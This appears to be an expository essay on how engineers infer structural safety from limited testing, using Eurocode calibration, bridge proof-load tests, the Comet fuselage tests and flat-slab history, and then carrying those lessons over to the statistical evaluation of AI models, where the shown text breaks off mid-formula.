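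One of the code's factors covers punching, where a column breaks through a concrete slab. For slabs without shear reinforcement, the committee's figures are V = 13.7% and μ = 1.085. With this V, the exponential is about 1.52, and dividing it by μ gives 1.4, the factor in the code.

The 13.7% combines several sources of uncertainty. Variation in the concrete's strength, as measured in standard test cylinders, accounts for only about 6% of the total variance, while about 60% comes from errors in the formula engineers use to predict punching. If researchers found a formula with half the error, the factor could drop to about 1.25. So a partial factor applied to a material can mostly cover errors in the theory.

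Annex D has a second procedure for measuring this kind of error. Engineers test a range of specimens, calculate the strength of each from its measured dimensions and material properties, and compare the calculated strengths with the test results. If the formula is wrong by a consistent proportion, they correct for it. They then treat the remaining disagreement as scatter and add it to the scatter in the dimensions and material properties.

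According to the 2002 edition of the code, the committees set most of the proposed factors mainly by calibrating them to a long tradition of building, and statistics played a smaller part. The calculated reliability of that tradition seems to be about right. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, a technical report by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, concludes that designs using the usual load factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable loads meet the 3.8 target on average, "with sufficient accuracy". Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee responsible for the standard, quotes this conclusion in the presentation *EN 1990 Eurocode*.

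When the experts optimised the load factors, the one for permanent loads fell to 1.20, while those for variable loads rose to 1.60 for imposed loads such as people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. This implies that the existing rules give structures that mainly carry snow a relatively small safety margin. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends smaller changes in the same direction, including a slightly larger factor for wind and snow and a lower one for the self-weight of materials that vary little.

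The committee did not adopt the optimised factors. Formichi explains that the theoretical basis was open to question, the track record of existing buildings gave no urgent reason to change, and the economic consequences could have been far-reaching. Probability theory therefore did not settle the matter. It seems right to give the track record this much weight, since a calculated index depends on assumptions about rare loads that few people have observed.

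Slobbe (2022) reports in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* that researchers in the committees for individual materials still do not generally use reliability-based calibration either, probably because it seems too complex. He does see clear improvements in the second generation of Eurocodes. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) say in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* that targets and load factors are still under discussion.

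### Why 7 in 100,000 is not a collapse rate

Committees use failure probabilities and the matching indices to calibrate the code and to compare the reliability of different structures. The 2002 edition describes these figures as "only notional values" that need not represent actual failure rates, so the target should not be read as a forecast that 7 in every 100,000 structural members will fail within 50 years.

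One reason is human error, such as a designer overlooking a load or a builder leaving out reinforcement. The actual frequency of failure depends heavily on such mistakes, and the partial factors do not cover them. Formichi's presentation shows that the second edition still makes no allowance for gross human errors.

Under the code, checking by people is meant to catch errors. The 2002 edition sorts structures into three reliability classes. In the lowest, the target reliability index is 3.3 and designers may check their own calculations. In the middle class a different person checks them, and in the highest the checker comes from a separate organisation. The code also allows engineers to multiply the load factors by 0.9 in the lowest class and 1.1 in the highest. A 10% increase would do little to protect a building if its designer had left out the snow load, and for the highest class the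 code gives preference to other measures, such as better checking.

The other reason is that the number depends on conventions. *Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), recommends that engineers calculate failure probabilities with standardised types of distribution. Engineers can then compare a steel beam fairly with a concrete one, although the standard distribution may be wrong for both. *Reliability Requirements* similarly treats calculated risk as an attribute of the analysis and its assumptions, not of the physical structure.

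### When the sample or the curve is wrong

Engineers may use Annex D's statistical methods only when the test results come from identified, sufficiently homogeneous populations and there are enough results. The annex sets no general minimum number, but it states that one test, or very few, cannot support a classical statistical interpretation, so the engineer has to combine the result with extensive earlier knowledge. The result applies only to the specifications and loads in the tests, unless earlier tests or theory support extending it to others.

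The first condition is easy to break without noticing. Suppose nine out of ten boards from a sawmill have an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, while one in ten has a hidden flaw and breaks at about 50. A random sample of six boards will include no flawed ones 53% of the time. The characteristic value will then typically be near 78, and more than 10% of the sawmill's boards will be weaker than that, instead of the intended 5%. If the sample includes one flawed board, the measured scatter increases and the characteristic value drops to about 43.

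More tests would help, but finding and removing the flawed boards first would help more. The methods in CEN's *Timber structures* (2016), the European standard for characteristic values of timber products, accordingly apply to a sample from a clearly defined reference population.

A homogeneous population can still follow a different distribution from the one the engineer assumes. Annex D's tables assume a normal or log-normal distribution. Suppose the strengths have a true mean of 100 and a true standard deviation of 10, but follow a Gumbel distribution with a long lower tail, which statisticians use to model the weakest of many links. The mistake has little effect at the characteristic value of 84, where about 6.6% of specimens are weaker instead of 5%. But at the design value of 70, about 1.1% are weaker, nearly ten times the 0.12% expected under a normal distribution.

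An ordinary test programme would not reveal this. About one specimen in 90 would break below the design value under the Gumbel distribution, and about one in 850 under the bell curve. In either case, a test of 30 specimens would probably include none, leaving engineers with no direct evidence about the part of the curve that determines whether the design is safe.

When there are few tests, the result can depend heavily on which of the annex's two permitted distributions is used. For four tests with an average of 100 and a scatter of 10%, the direct route gives a design value below zero with a normal distribution and about 32 with a log-normal one. The characteristic value of six specimens changes only from 78 to 80. Some product standards specify which distribution to use. For wood-based panels, CEN's *EN 1058:2024* (2024) prescribes a log-normal distribution for the 5% values of mechanical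 properties, which makes manufacturers' figures comparable even if the distribution does not fit every panel.

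## What does surviving an overload show?

Engineers learn little about the rare weak copies of a design by testing a sample. They can avoid some of the guesswork by applying a proof load to every item before it goes into service and rejecting the ones that fail. A prototype test may use the same overload and equipment, but on only one example of the design.

When a crane hook holds twice its rated load in a test, its owner knows that this hook was strong enough that day, even though others from the same forge may be weak. If a different hook goes onto the crane, the owner still needs a reason to believe it is like the one tested.

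In *Structural reliability updating through proof load testing*, a doctoral thesis on concrete bridges, De Vries (2026) explains that a proof load changes the shape of the strength distribution for one particular structure, whereas sample tests improve engineers' estimate of the average and scatter of a whole population.

### Cutting off the weak end

Suppose nobody has measured a structure's resistance, but experience with similar structures suggests a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The highest load effect in a year is also normal, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. The margin between resistance and load effect then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(20² + 8²) = 21.5. The reliability index is therefore 50/21.5 = 2.3, and the structure has about a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year.

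Now engineers apply a load effect of 70, and the structure holds. Its resistance must be at least 70, so they cut off the part of the curve below 70 and scale up the rest until the probabilities add up to one again. De Vries traces this cut-off to work from the 1980s, including a 1984 paper by Lin and Nowak. The new failure probability is

P(resistance is above 70, but next year's load effect is higher still) / P(resistance is above 70)

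which is 0.000124 / 0.933, or about 1 in 7,500. The test has made failure about 75 times less likely, as far as the engineers can tell, without making the structure any stronger. The cost is that about 7% of such structures would fail the test.

Structures of the same design have a lot in common, so a test on one is some evidence about the others. If their strengths were unrelated, loading a neighbouring structure instead would have left the first structure's chance of failing at 1 in 100.

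The cutoff is rarely this sharp, because a test crew can weigh its trucks accurately but engineers have to calculate the force those trucks produce at a given point in a beam. Suppose the load effect in the test had a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 7. A structure with a resistance of 65 could then have survived because the actual load effect was only 63. The sharp edge in the curve therefore becomes a slope. A structure with a resistance of 50 would almost never survive the test, one with 70 would survive half the time, and one with 90 would nearly always survive. This 10% uncertainty in the load effect more than triples the failure probability after the test, to about 1 in 2,100.

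The inference also depends on being able to rank loads from lighter to heavier. A beam that holds 70 would have held 60 too, but it is much less clear what would make one input to an AI system "heavier" than another.

### Choosing the load

Bridge engineers calculate the load they aim for, called the target load, from the reliability they need. For existing bridges on Dutch highways, de Vries uses a yearly reliability index of at least 4, which means a yearly failure probability of at most about 1 in 32,000. Traffic loads are fairly well known because sensors in the road record the axle weights of passing trucks. The bridge's resistance is often harder to estimate because the drawings of many old bridges are missing and the concrete and steel may have deteriorated.

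De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2025), in *Structural reliability updating on the basis of proof load testing and monitoring data*, describe a lower-bound method that does not need a model of the resistance. During the test, the bridge carried its own weight plus the test load. In service, it carries its own weight plus traffic. If engineers assume that the bridge is only just as strong as the test has shown, its own weight cancels out and the margin is

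test load effect − traffic load effect

In the full version, each side also has a random factor for errors in calculating load effects, and the traffic side has another for uncertainty in the traffic statistics. The calculation counts only the strength the bridge has demonstrated.

In the example above, the lower-bound method gives a failure probability of at most about 1 in 160, which is the chance that the yearly load effect exceeds 70. The table compares the two approaches for three test loads, ignoring uncertainty in the test loads.

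| Test load | Structures that fail the test | Yearly failure probability of a survivor | Lower-bound method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 100 | no limit |
| 60 | 2.3% | 1 in 630 | at most 1 in 9 |
| 70 | 6.7% | 1 in 7,500 | at most 1 in 160 |
| 80 | 16% | 1 in 380,000 | at most 1 in 11,000 |

The engineers can partly make up for knowing less about the structure by testing with a heavier load. To show a failure probability of 1 in 7,500 with the lower-bound method, they would have to raise the test load from 70 to 79, which would break about 15% of structures instead of 7%.

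Standards usually give the target load as a multiple of a standard traffic load. The default factor in the American manual for bridge evaluation is 1.4. This factor means little without the traffic load it multiplies. When de Vries calculated the factors that Dutch traffic requires, they were considerably larger with the American load models than with the European one. This is because the European model assumes axles of 300 kilonewtons, while the American ones assume 145.

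A heavier test also puts the bridge at more risk while the load is on it. In *Reliability of I-girder PC bridges through proof load testing*, Addonizio, de Vries and colleagues (2024) calculated this risk for an Italian highway bridge from the 1960s, using Dutch traffic data. Before any test, the undamaged bridge had a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 94,000. A test at the European standard traffic load would have about a 1 in 8,200 chance of making the bridge fail. If the bridge survived, its failure probability would drop to 1 in 430,000. At 1.5 times that load, the chance of failure during the test would be about 1 in 39. The calculated failure probability afterwards would be far below one in a million, although numbers that small depend heavily on the assumed distributions.

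### Getting by with a lighter test

A test crew can observe how much a bridge cracks under the load, as well as whether it survives. If two bridges hold, the one that barely cracks is probably much stronger than the one that cracks a lot. De Vries and colleagues use such measurements to estimate how much strength is left, and combine this estimate with the fact that the structure survived. They tried the method on two cases.

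The first is a hypothetical slab bridge with a span of 9 metres and no reinforcement against shear failure, in which a diagonal crack splits the concrete near a support. The researchers represented strips of the slab with five concrete beams that a laboratory had already loaded until they broke, while cameras recorded the cracks. They compared the crack width at each stage with the load the beam eventually carried. According to the curve they fitted, a beam with a crack about 0.05 millimetres wide could carry on average 2.2 times its current load, and one with a 0.16-millimetre crack could carry 1.8 times.

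With the lower-bound method, the bridge would need a test load of 1.59 times the traffic load that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Using the crack measurements reduced the required test load by about 20%, to 1.26 times that traffic load.

This result needs some caution. The bridge is hypothetical, so the authors assumed crack readings based on the same laboratory beams. The cracks at a load of 1.26 would be about 0.04 millimetres wide, but the camera data were so noisy below 0.08 millimetres that the authors relied on the fitted curve instead. They consider the curve conservative, and a different statistical treatment gave higher reliability. But they also write that the study's value lies in its method rather than the particular loads it produced.

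The second case is a real viaduct, De Beek, which opened in 1963 and crosses a Dutch highway. In 2015 an assessment found it too weak, and the authorities reduced its two traffic lanes to one. That November, a crew loaded one span in steps from 600 to 1,750 kilonewtons (about 61 to 178 tonnes) and measured how far the steel bars in the concrete stretched. No laboratory had tested similar bridge decks, so de Vries and colleagues calculated the deck's bending strength. They adjusted the calculation to match the measurements and ran it with 100 random combinations of dimensions and material properties. The required load fell from 1.55 to 1.12 times the same rare traffic load. They report a 25% reduction, though the two figures imply about 28%.

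A lighter test would have been much safer for the viaduct. The calculated chance that the steel would start to stretch permanently was about 1 in 1,400 at a load of 1.12, and about 1 in 5 at the highest load the crew applied. The lighter test is possible only because there is a decent theory of how concrete decks bend, so we can learn little from this case about products that have no such theory.

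### Years of traffic

In a sense, every truck that crosses a bridge is a small proof test. Suppose nobody tests the structure in the example before it enters service, and each year's highest load is independent of the others. After one year without failure, the yearly failure probability falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 180. After ten years it is about 1 in 750, and after fifty about 1 in 2,800.

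The highest load in fifty years would typically be about 68, close to the test load of 70. The service record is still weaker evidence than the test, mainly because nobody knows how high the loads went. A crossing by a vehicle known to be heavy is more useful. Addonizio and colleagues suggest that authorities with many bridges and little money could count past crossings by exceptional vehicles as proof loads, but only if the bridge has not deteriorated since.

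That condition is hard to meet for old structures. De Vries modelled a hypothetical slab bridge from 1960. With constant traffic and no deterioration, its yearly reliability slowly increased as the service record grew. With heavier traffic and gradual deterioration, its reliability fell below the required level around 2020, even though the bridge had never failed.

He then repeated the calculation with only a vague idea of the bridge's original strength. Sixty years of surviving traffic never raised the reliability index to the target of 4, and most of the improvement came in the first year. To reach 4, the engineers would have to add a proof load, and with so little known about the bridge's strength, the calculated chance of failure during the first test was 38%. A long service record is good evidence that a bridge can carry ordinary traffic, but the authorities are worried about loads so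 rare that they may not have occurred yet.

### Pressure tests

A boiler or pressure vessel is an easier case. The code prescribes a fixed multiple of the working pressure, such as 1.5 times for power boilers, so the inspector does not need to choose a target load for each one. This works reasonably well because the main load is a single quantity, pressure, which the operator can limit. If a relief valve opens before the load effect reaches 60, and the vessel has held 70, pressure alone should not burst the vessel until it has lost strength. As long as the valve works, the engineers no longer need statistics about rare loads.

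The argument is much weaker without a relief valve to cap the pressure. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, studied high-pressure equipment for oil wells on the seabed. Its *Appendix G* (2017) points out that subsea components have no relief valves. Conditions in a well can also differ greatly from the forecast, and inspectors can't reach many of the parts once they are installed.

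For the main study in *Evaluation of Pressure Rating Methods Recommended by API RP 17TR8* (2017), Aiken, Fraser and colleagues had two steel test bodies made for a working pressure of 20,000 pounds per square inch, then pressurised them with water until they ruptured. They call this a proof test, as ASME does, but it is a prototype test. Engineers divide the rupture pressure by a safety factor to get a working pressure. A factor of 1.8 means a part rated at 20,000 must not rupture below 36,000, and a factor of 2.1 raises this to 42,000. Aiken and colleagues recommend 2.1 when the rupture pressure is calculated. They would accept 1.8 only when it is measured in a real rupture, and only with a justification that the code's other requirements reduce the risk enough.

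Reviewers objected that two ruptures are not statistically significant. Argonne National Laboratory agreed but replied that even one or a few full-scale tests give far more confidence than none. The small sample is a concern because a later part could meet the specification with steel about a sixth weaker than the steel tested. The specification required the steel to withstand at least 75,000 pounds per square inch before stretching permanently, and the steel in the test bodies withstood more than 90,000.

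### Breaking a wing

Airliner manufacturers do much the same with a whole airframe. They fix one that will never fly in a rig and bend its wings with hydraulic jacks until they carry the ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the highest load expected in service.

In February 2006, the wing of the Airbus A380 test airframe broke at about 1.45 times the highest expected load, roughly 3% short of the required 1.5. Airbus reinforced the wing, which added about 30 kilograms, and the European and US authorities certified the aircraft that December. The certified wing therefore differs slightly from the one that broke, which is consistent with the American rule on proof of structure. Because the wing broke so close to the required load and at a known place, the engineers had a good check on their calculation and knew what to strengthen.

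If the wing had reached 1.5, the result would have shown little about how much strength varies between wings. Even if half of all wings were too weak, a single randomly chosen one would pass half the time. Manufacturers control this variation in other ways, with cautious material values and factory inspections. The wing test can reveal a design mistake that every copy shares.

### What the load did not reach

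A load tests a structure most severely where it produces the largest forces. De Vries calculated this effect for a hypothetical bridge with two 10-metre spans. After the bridge had survived a year of traffic, the reliability index for bending was 2.6 both at a critical point in the first span and above the middle support. A test load on the first span raised the index there to 4.3 but left the index above the support at 2.6. Three tests with loads at different positions raised the index to about 4 or more at every section he checked. The index for the whole bridge was lower, at 3.6, because the bridge fails if any one of its sections fails.

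When a crew can't test every part, it can compensate by increasing the load. For simple slab bridges, de Vries found that testing one of five similar sections requires a load 21% higher for bending and 66% higher for shear. The increase is larger for shear because shear strength varies more from one section to the next. If the sections differ too much, no increase is enough.

The same limit applies to ways of failing. A load in the middle of a span may show that the slab can bend safely but reveal little about shear near the supports. Christensen, Damsgaard and colleagues (2023) recommend in *Reliability-Based Proof Load Factors for Assessment of Bridges* that all plausible and relevant failure modes be considered in a test. But an engineer who has not thought of a failure mode is unlikely to place the load where it would appear. Loading the deck also does not show what would happen if a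 truck hit a pier or a flood washed away the soil under the foundations.

The result also goes out of date. In the example with a test load of 70, if corrosion later reduces the strength of every structure that passed by 10%, the yearly failure probability rises from 1 in 7,500 to about 1 in 580, which cancels most of the benefit of the test. De Vries planned one test of his 1960 bridge in 2020 and a heavier one in 2030 to keep it above the required reliability until 2040.

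The test itself can cause such a loss. A structure that holds 70 but cracks may not hold 70 again, though the calculation assumes that it would. Christensen and colleagues therefore advise crews to raise the load in smaller steps as they approach the target, pause for measurements between steps, and set limits in advance. Their limits include a crack width of 0.2 millimetres and a 25% change in stiffness. An overload can also have the opposite effect and make a metal specimen last longer in later tests than an ordinary copy would, so that those tests give a misleadingly long life. This happened with the fuselage of the Comet, the first jet airliner.

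## How much theory do these tests rely on?

A clause such as U-51 in the boiler code lets a maker do without a formula for the strength of one part, but the engineer still needs a good deal of general mechanics to interpret the test result. The Comet's makers had plenty of test results, but they misjudged what an earlier overload had done to the metal in the test fuselage.

The 4-metre timber beam broke at 7.5 kilonewtons per metre. The engineer converted that load into a bending moment of 15 kilonewton-metres using equilibrium, the rule that the forces and turning effects on a body at rest must balance. The rule applies to any material, including one nobody has seen before. It also lets the engineer apply the result to other floors without breaking more beams. For example, a similar beam spanning 3 metres should reach the same moment at 8 × 15 / 3² = 13.3 kilonewtons per metre.

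That prediction assumes that the shorter beam fails in the same way. A short, heavily loaded beam may instead split along the grain near a support, so the engineer also needs a list of the ways a beam can fail. The engineer also assumes continuity, meaning that a small change in the span changes the strength only slightly, so tests at 3 and 5 metres are evidence about 4. For larger changes, such as a beam twice as big in every direction, the engineer needs a scaling rule.

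Annex D builds much of this into the test plan, through a written prediction and pilot tests for uncertain failure modes. In BSI's 2002 edition, the prediction should allow for imperfections and effects of scale, and the plan specifies the loading history and how the rig restrains the specimen. Afterwards the engineer compares the results with the prediction. If they differ significantly, the engineer should look for an explanation, perhaps by testing under different conditions or changing the theory. Even a rough prediction can help the engineer notice that something unexpected has happened.

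In some approvals, the test mainly serves to check a calculation. *Certification by Analysis* (Santandrea, Damiano and Anisimov, 2025) describes how RISE, a Swedish laboratory and certification body, approves scaffolding. The laboratory loads a section 8 metres high until it fails, and engineers simulate the same test on a computer. If the failure loads and deformations agree to within 10%, the engineers extend the computer model to a scaffold 24 metres high and use it to calculate the permitted load.

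However, calculations also need to be checked. In a comparison of fire assessments for steel beams, the simulated results varied more than the physical ones, and about 13% of the simulated results were less conservative than the physical ones.

### Floors that passed before anyone could calculate them

A flat slab is a concrete floor that rests directly on columns, without beams. *The Design of Flat Slab Structures* (Faulkes, 1974) traces its use in the United States to the engineer C. A. P. Turner, who published the idea in 1905 and built the first example in Minneapolis in 1906. The city's building department permitted it only as an experimental structure that had to pass a load test. To pass, no panel could sag more than five-eighths of an inch at its centre under almost three times the design load. The largest sag was a quarter of an inch, with two adjacent panels loaded.

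Between 1906 and 1913, builders used flat slabs in about 80% of buildings with design loads of 100 pounds per square foot or more. Turner claimed in 1914 to have experience with between 1,000 and 2,000 such structures. Engineers still could not agree on how to do the design calculations for one. In 1910 Angus McMillan applied six current methods to the same 20-foot-square panel, and the steel required ranged from 549 to 2,189 pounds. Turner's method gave the lowest figure, 549 pounds, which rose to 718 pounds at the lower steel stress he recommended. Nervous clients demanded bonds of up to $100,000 as a guarantee. Yet the slabs passed their load tests easily, whatever method the designer had used.

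From 1910, engineers also measured how far the steel bars in loaded floors stretched, and calculated the bending moments from those readings. The moments were small, which seemed to support Turner.

In *Statical Limitations upon the Steel Requirement in Reinforced Concrete Flat Slab Floors* (1914), the Boston engineer J. R. Nichols accepted that equilibrium could not give the stresses in a slab, but showed that it sets lower limits on them.

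A square panel in the middle of a large, evenly loaded floor has a span L between columns and carries a total load W. The half of the panel between a line of columns and mid-span carries W/2, and the centre of that load is L/4 from the column line. By symmetry, no vertical force passes through the slab at mid-span, so the columns must support the whole half-panel. The load and the support together exert a turning moment of W/2 × L/4 = WL/8 on the half-panel. Only bending in the slab can resist this, so the moments over the columns and at mid-span must add up to WL/8.

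Real columns have some width, which brings the support closer to the load. For columns with round heads of diameter c, Nichols gave the approximate formula

total moment = (WL / 8) × (1 − 2c / 3L)²

If the column head is a fifth as wide as the span, the total is about 75% of WL/8. The formula doesn't show how the slab divides this total among places. Nichols compared this to knowing that three stones together weigh 6 pounds. Nobody can tell what each one weighs, but the heaviest must weigh at least 2 pounds.

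The moments that engineers had calculated from their readings fell well short of Nichols's total, ranging from 30% to 74% of it in six floors that Faulkes lists. Either the engineers had misread the evidence or concrete floors did not obey Newton's laws. Some prominent people were willing to doubt the laws. Professor Eddy of Minnesota argued that in a slab, unlike a beam, the moment of the loads need not equal the internal resistance. Turner called Nichols's reasoning "the most unique combination of multifarious absurdities imaginable."

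Westergaard and Slater gave the explanation in *Moments and Stresses in Slabs* (1921). Slater tested 84 concrete beams to find how the stretch of the steel relates to the bending moment. Earlier testers had used a formula that assumes the concrete carries no tension. This is roughly true at a crack, but between cracks the concrete still carries some of the tension. The instruments averaged the stretch over 8 to 15 inches, so they missed the peaks at the cracks. In beams with little steel and a light load, the measured stress could be as low as a quarter of the calculated stress. Flat slabs had little steel too. The empty panels around the loaded ones also helped, though Faulkes considers this a smaller effect.

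So the load tests were good evidence that those floors could carry the test load. But the testers had taken for granted the formula for converting stretch into moment, and it was wrong.

A better theory existed before Turner's first slab. Westergaard and Slater point out that in 1872 Lavoinne had analysed flat boiler bottoms held up by bolts, which is essentially the same problem. Four of McMillan's six methods drew instead on Grashof, whose solution was wrong because it ignored some of the conditions at the plate's edges.

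### Fifty years at 72%

As a compromise, a joint committee first set the design moment at 85% of Nichols's total, and the American Concrete Institute lowered it to 72% in its 1920 code. A year later Slater removed the main reason for this reduction, but the institute kept the figure until 1971, apart from an increase in 1963 for slabs on small columns. In 1933 a Californian code introduced a more general method of calculation that did satisfy equilibrium, but it cut the calculated moments over the columns by 40% to bring the results back into line with the old rule. An engineer following Annex D would have had to look for the cause of the disagreement before choosing a number.

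In 1928 the institute did restrict the 72% rule to floors like those in the tests. The floors had to have at least three rows of panels in each direction, and no panel could be more than a third longer than it was wide.

The codes left out more than a quarter of the moment, though the floors still had to carry all of it. Few slabs fell, because the safety margin covered the difference. A slab designed for 72% of the moment with a nominal safety factor of 2 has a real factor of about 1.44, which is low but enough for it to stand. L. J. Mensch, who distrusted the promoters' claims, said in 1914 that flat slabs had a safety factor of about 2, while floors with girders had 4 or more.

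Other things probably helped. The steel over a column can yield without snapping, which shifts some of the moment to the middle of the span. A panel with stiff surroundings also acts partly as a shallow arch. In 1963 Brotchie calculated that this could reduce the total moment by 17–20%, although the benefit largely disappears when every bay is loaded at once. Few floors ever carry their full design load everywhere.

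### The Comet's 18,000 cycles

De Havilland knew that the Comet went beyond existing experience. Its cabin pressure was up to 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, a difference about 50% greater than in other airliners. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times this working pressure without permanent deformation, and to have a design strength of twice the working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company exceeded both requirements by designing the cabin for 2½ times the working pressure and testing it to twice the working pressure (16.5 pounds per square inch).

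The company had a theoretical reason for the higher test pressure. It believed that a cabin undamaged by twice its working pressure would not fail in service from fatigue, the gradual cracking that repeated loads cause. The Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements for British airliners, believed this too.

De Havilland's engineers tested a 26-foot front section of the Comet's cabin. They loaded it about 30 times to pressures between the working pressure and twice that, then 2,000 times to slightly above the working pressure. Passenger flights began in May 1952. Over the following year officials started drafting rules for fatigue tests of pressure cabins, so in 1953 the company put the same section through about 16,000 more cycles at the working pressure. It cracked at the corner of a window after a total of about 18,000 cycles. The margin looked ample, because the company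 expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life and none had made more than about 800 when the 1953 tests began.

On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet services while a committee looked for possible causes. The resulting modifications covered a range of concerns, from fire risks to the wings, but de Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 cycles had ruled out cabin fatigue. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, G-ALYY broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

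The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to simulate flights. It used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After 1,830 more simulated flights, the cabin split at the corner of a window.

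| Cabin | Earlier test to twice working pressure? | Pressurisations before failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | Yes | about 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | No | 3,060 |
| G-ALYP, near Elba | No | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | No | 900 |

The test section had lasted 14 times as long as one of the lost aircraft and 20 times as long as the other. The main reason seems to be the overload. Stress concentrates at the corner of a window, and the laboratory estimated that it reached 43,000 pounds per square inch there at the working pressure. De Havilland's figure of 28,000 was an average over 2 or 3 inches of metal. The laboratory's estimate implies a stress of 86,000 at twice the working pressure, about 30% more than the metal's breaking strength, yet the test section had not broken.

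According to the inquiry, the metal at the corners had stretched permanently, while most of the skin around it remained elastic. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. The next pressurisation had to undo this squeeze first, so the peak stress was lower than before. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls this process cold-working and attributes the section's long life largely to it.

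The inquiry considered this at least a partial explanation. A stiff bulkhead closed the end of the test section, near the windows in question, and could have changed the stresses around them. Fatigue lives also vary widely, by at least 9 to 1 among nominally identical structures under high stress. Variation of that size could easily account for the differences between the three aircraft, since 3,060 is only 3.4 times 900, but it is a much less convincing explanation for 18,000.

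De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the overload might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought the margin was large enough to allow for it. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report accepts that this was reasonable given what engineers knew then. If the company had tested only to the required 1⅓ times the working pressure, its fatigue test would probably have been more realistic. The test section differed from a production Comet in its loading history and restraints, two of the things that Annex D now tells engineers to specify.

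The inquiry recommended calculating the stresses in detail, checking them with strain gauges, and testing two complete cabins, one for strength and one for fatigue. According to the FAA, British rules from July 1956 required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

Engineers also need some theory to choose a proof load that won't damage the product. Under *UFC 4-390-01* (2003), a US military manual, they can verify some pressure vessels by testing them at 1.5 times the maximum operating pressure. The calculated failure pressure must be far enough above the test pressure to prevent damage.

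### Why proportions worked for cathedrals

Medieval masons had no equations of equilibrium, yet many of their cathedrals still stand. According to Ingenia's *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, builders found the correct shapes by trial and error and turned them into rules, such as limiting a column's height to a multiple of its diameter. If precedent was enough for a cathedral, perhaps an authority could approve an AI model because it resembles earlier models that behaved well.

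In *Introduction* (2025), the opening chapter of a book on Gothic structures, the engineer Jacques Heyman explains why the rules worked. A structure needs strength, stiffness and stability, but for masonry usually only stability is critical. The stresses are normally far too low to crush the stone, so whether a structure stands depends mainly on its shape. An arch is stable if it contains its line of thrust, the path that the compressive force takes from stone to stone.

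If a mason makes an arch twice as large in every direction, the line of thrust grows in proportion and stays inside the stone. A small church was therefore good evidence about a large one. The same reasoning fails for a timber beam that carries only its own weight. Doubling every dimension makes the bending moment 16 times as large but the resistance to bending only 8 times as large, so the stress doubles. The masons did not need to know this, but their rules would have failed if masonry behaved like timber.

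Modern analysis of masonry also needs less theory than one might expect. According to Ingenia, a slight settlement of the foundations or a lurch in the wind can greatly change the stresses inside a building, so there is little point in calculating their exact values. Heyman assumes that the stone does not crush, that the joints cannot resist tension and that the blocks do not slide. An engineer then needs only to find one line of thrust that balances the loads and lies entirely within the masonry. Boothby and Coronelli (2024) caution in *The Stone Skeleton* that this result relies on limiting assumptions about how arches behave.

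People can follow rules of proportion without knowing why they work. *Some Historical Notes* (Heyman, 2025) gives the example of the disputes over how to continue Milan cathedral, where the rules persisted even though the builders seemed to be losing the intuitive reasons for them. Builders who don't know why a rule works can't tell which changes are safe. Bridge designers who stretched proven designs too far had the same problem. An authority that approved AI models by precedent would have it too, because it would not know which differences between models matter.

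### The background facts a test needs

Engineers rely on the following facts when they interpret a strength test, and most of them are missing or incomplete for a trained model.

- Forces balance. This let Nichols show that other people's conclusions were wrong without testing a floor himself. No comparable law connects a model's behaviour on one set of inputs with its behaviour on another. A language model's probabilities for the next word do add up to one, but this puts no useful limit on how often it causes harm.
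- Engineers can rank loads by severity. For most AI inputs, nobody has such a ranking.
- Small changes have small effects. This holds only weakly for neural networks. Their outputs usually change continuously with the input numbers, but sometimes so steeply that an alteration too slight for a person to notice changes the label of an image.
- Results carry over to other sizes and versions by a known rule. AI developers have no dependable rule for carrying a safety result over to a larger or retrained model.
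- The list of ways to fail is nearly complete. AI developers have lists from red-teaming and past incidents, but no theory that tells them how much is missing.
- A reading corresponds to the quantity that matters. Slater could check this by breaking beams. An AI evaluator can sometimes do the equivalent, for example by running a program that a model has written, but for many kinds of harm people don't agree on what to measure.
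- The specimen matches the product, and earlier tests have not changed it. Here AI developers have an advantage over de Havilland, since they can deploy an exact copy of the weights they tested, and running a test does not alter those weights. They lose this advantage if they train the model further or change the software around it.

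## How much failure-free testing would an AI system need?

Evaluators test a trained model by sampling inputs. A laboratory that breaks six beams chooses the load and tests several beams because they vary, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so testing a second copy reveals nothing that testing the first couldn't. With a language model, evaluators also sample responses, because the program usually picks each word partly at random, and a prompt that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow.

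If one floor beam in 1,000 has a hidden crack, a town with 1,000 of these beams has about one in danger of failing. But if an AI model has a flaw, every copy has it, and the same input can trigger it in all of them. Many copies may then fail at once, for instance when a news event prompts thousands of people to ask the same unusual question.

To estimate a system's failure rate in real use, evaluators have to draw test inputs from its operational profile, which describes the inputs and conditions the system meets in use and how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The calculations below assume that evaluators know the profile, and this assumption is often the weakest part of the argument.

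### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet, and each test is an independent draw from those inputs. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Even a poor model might pass all n by luck. Evaluators therefore look for the failure rate at which that luck has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

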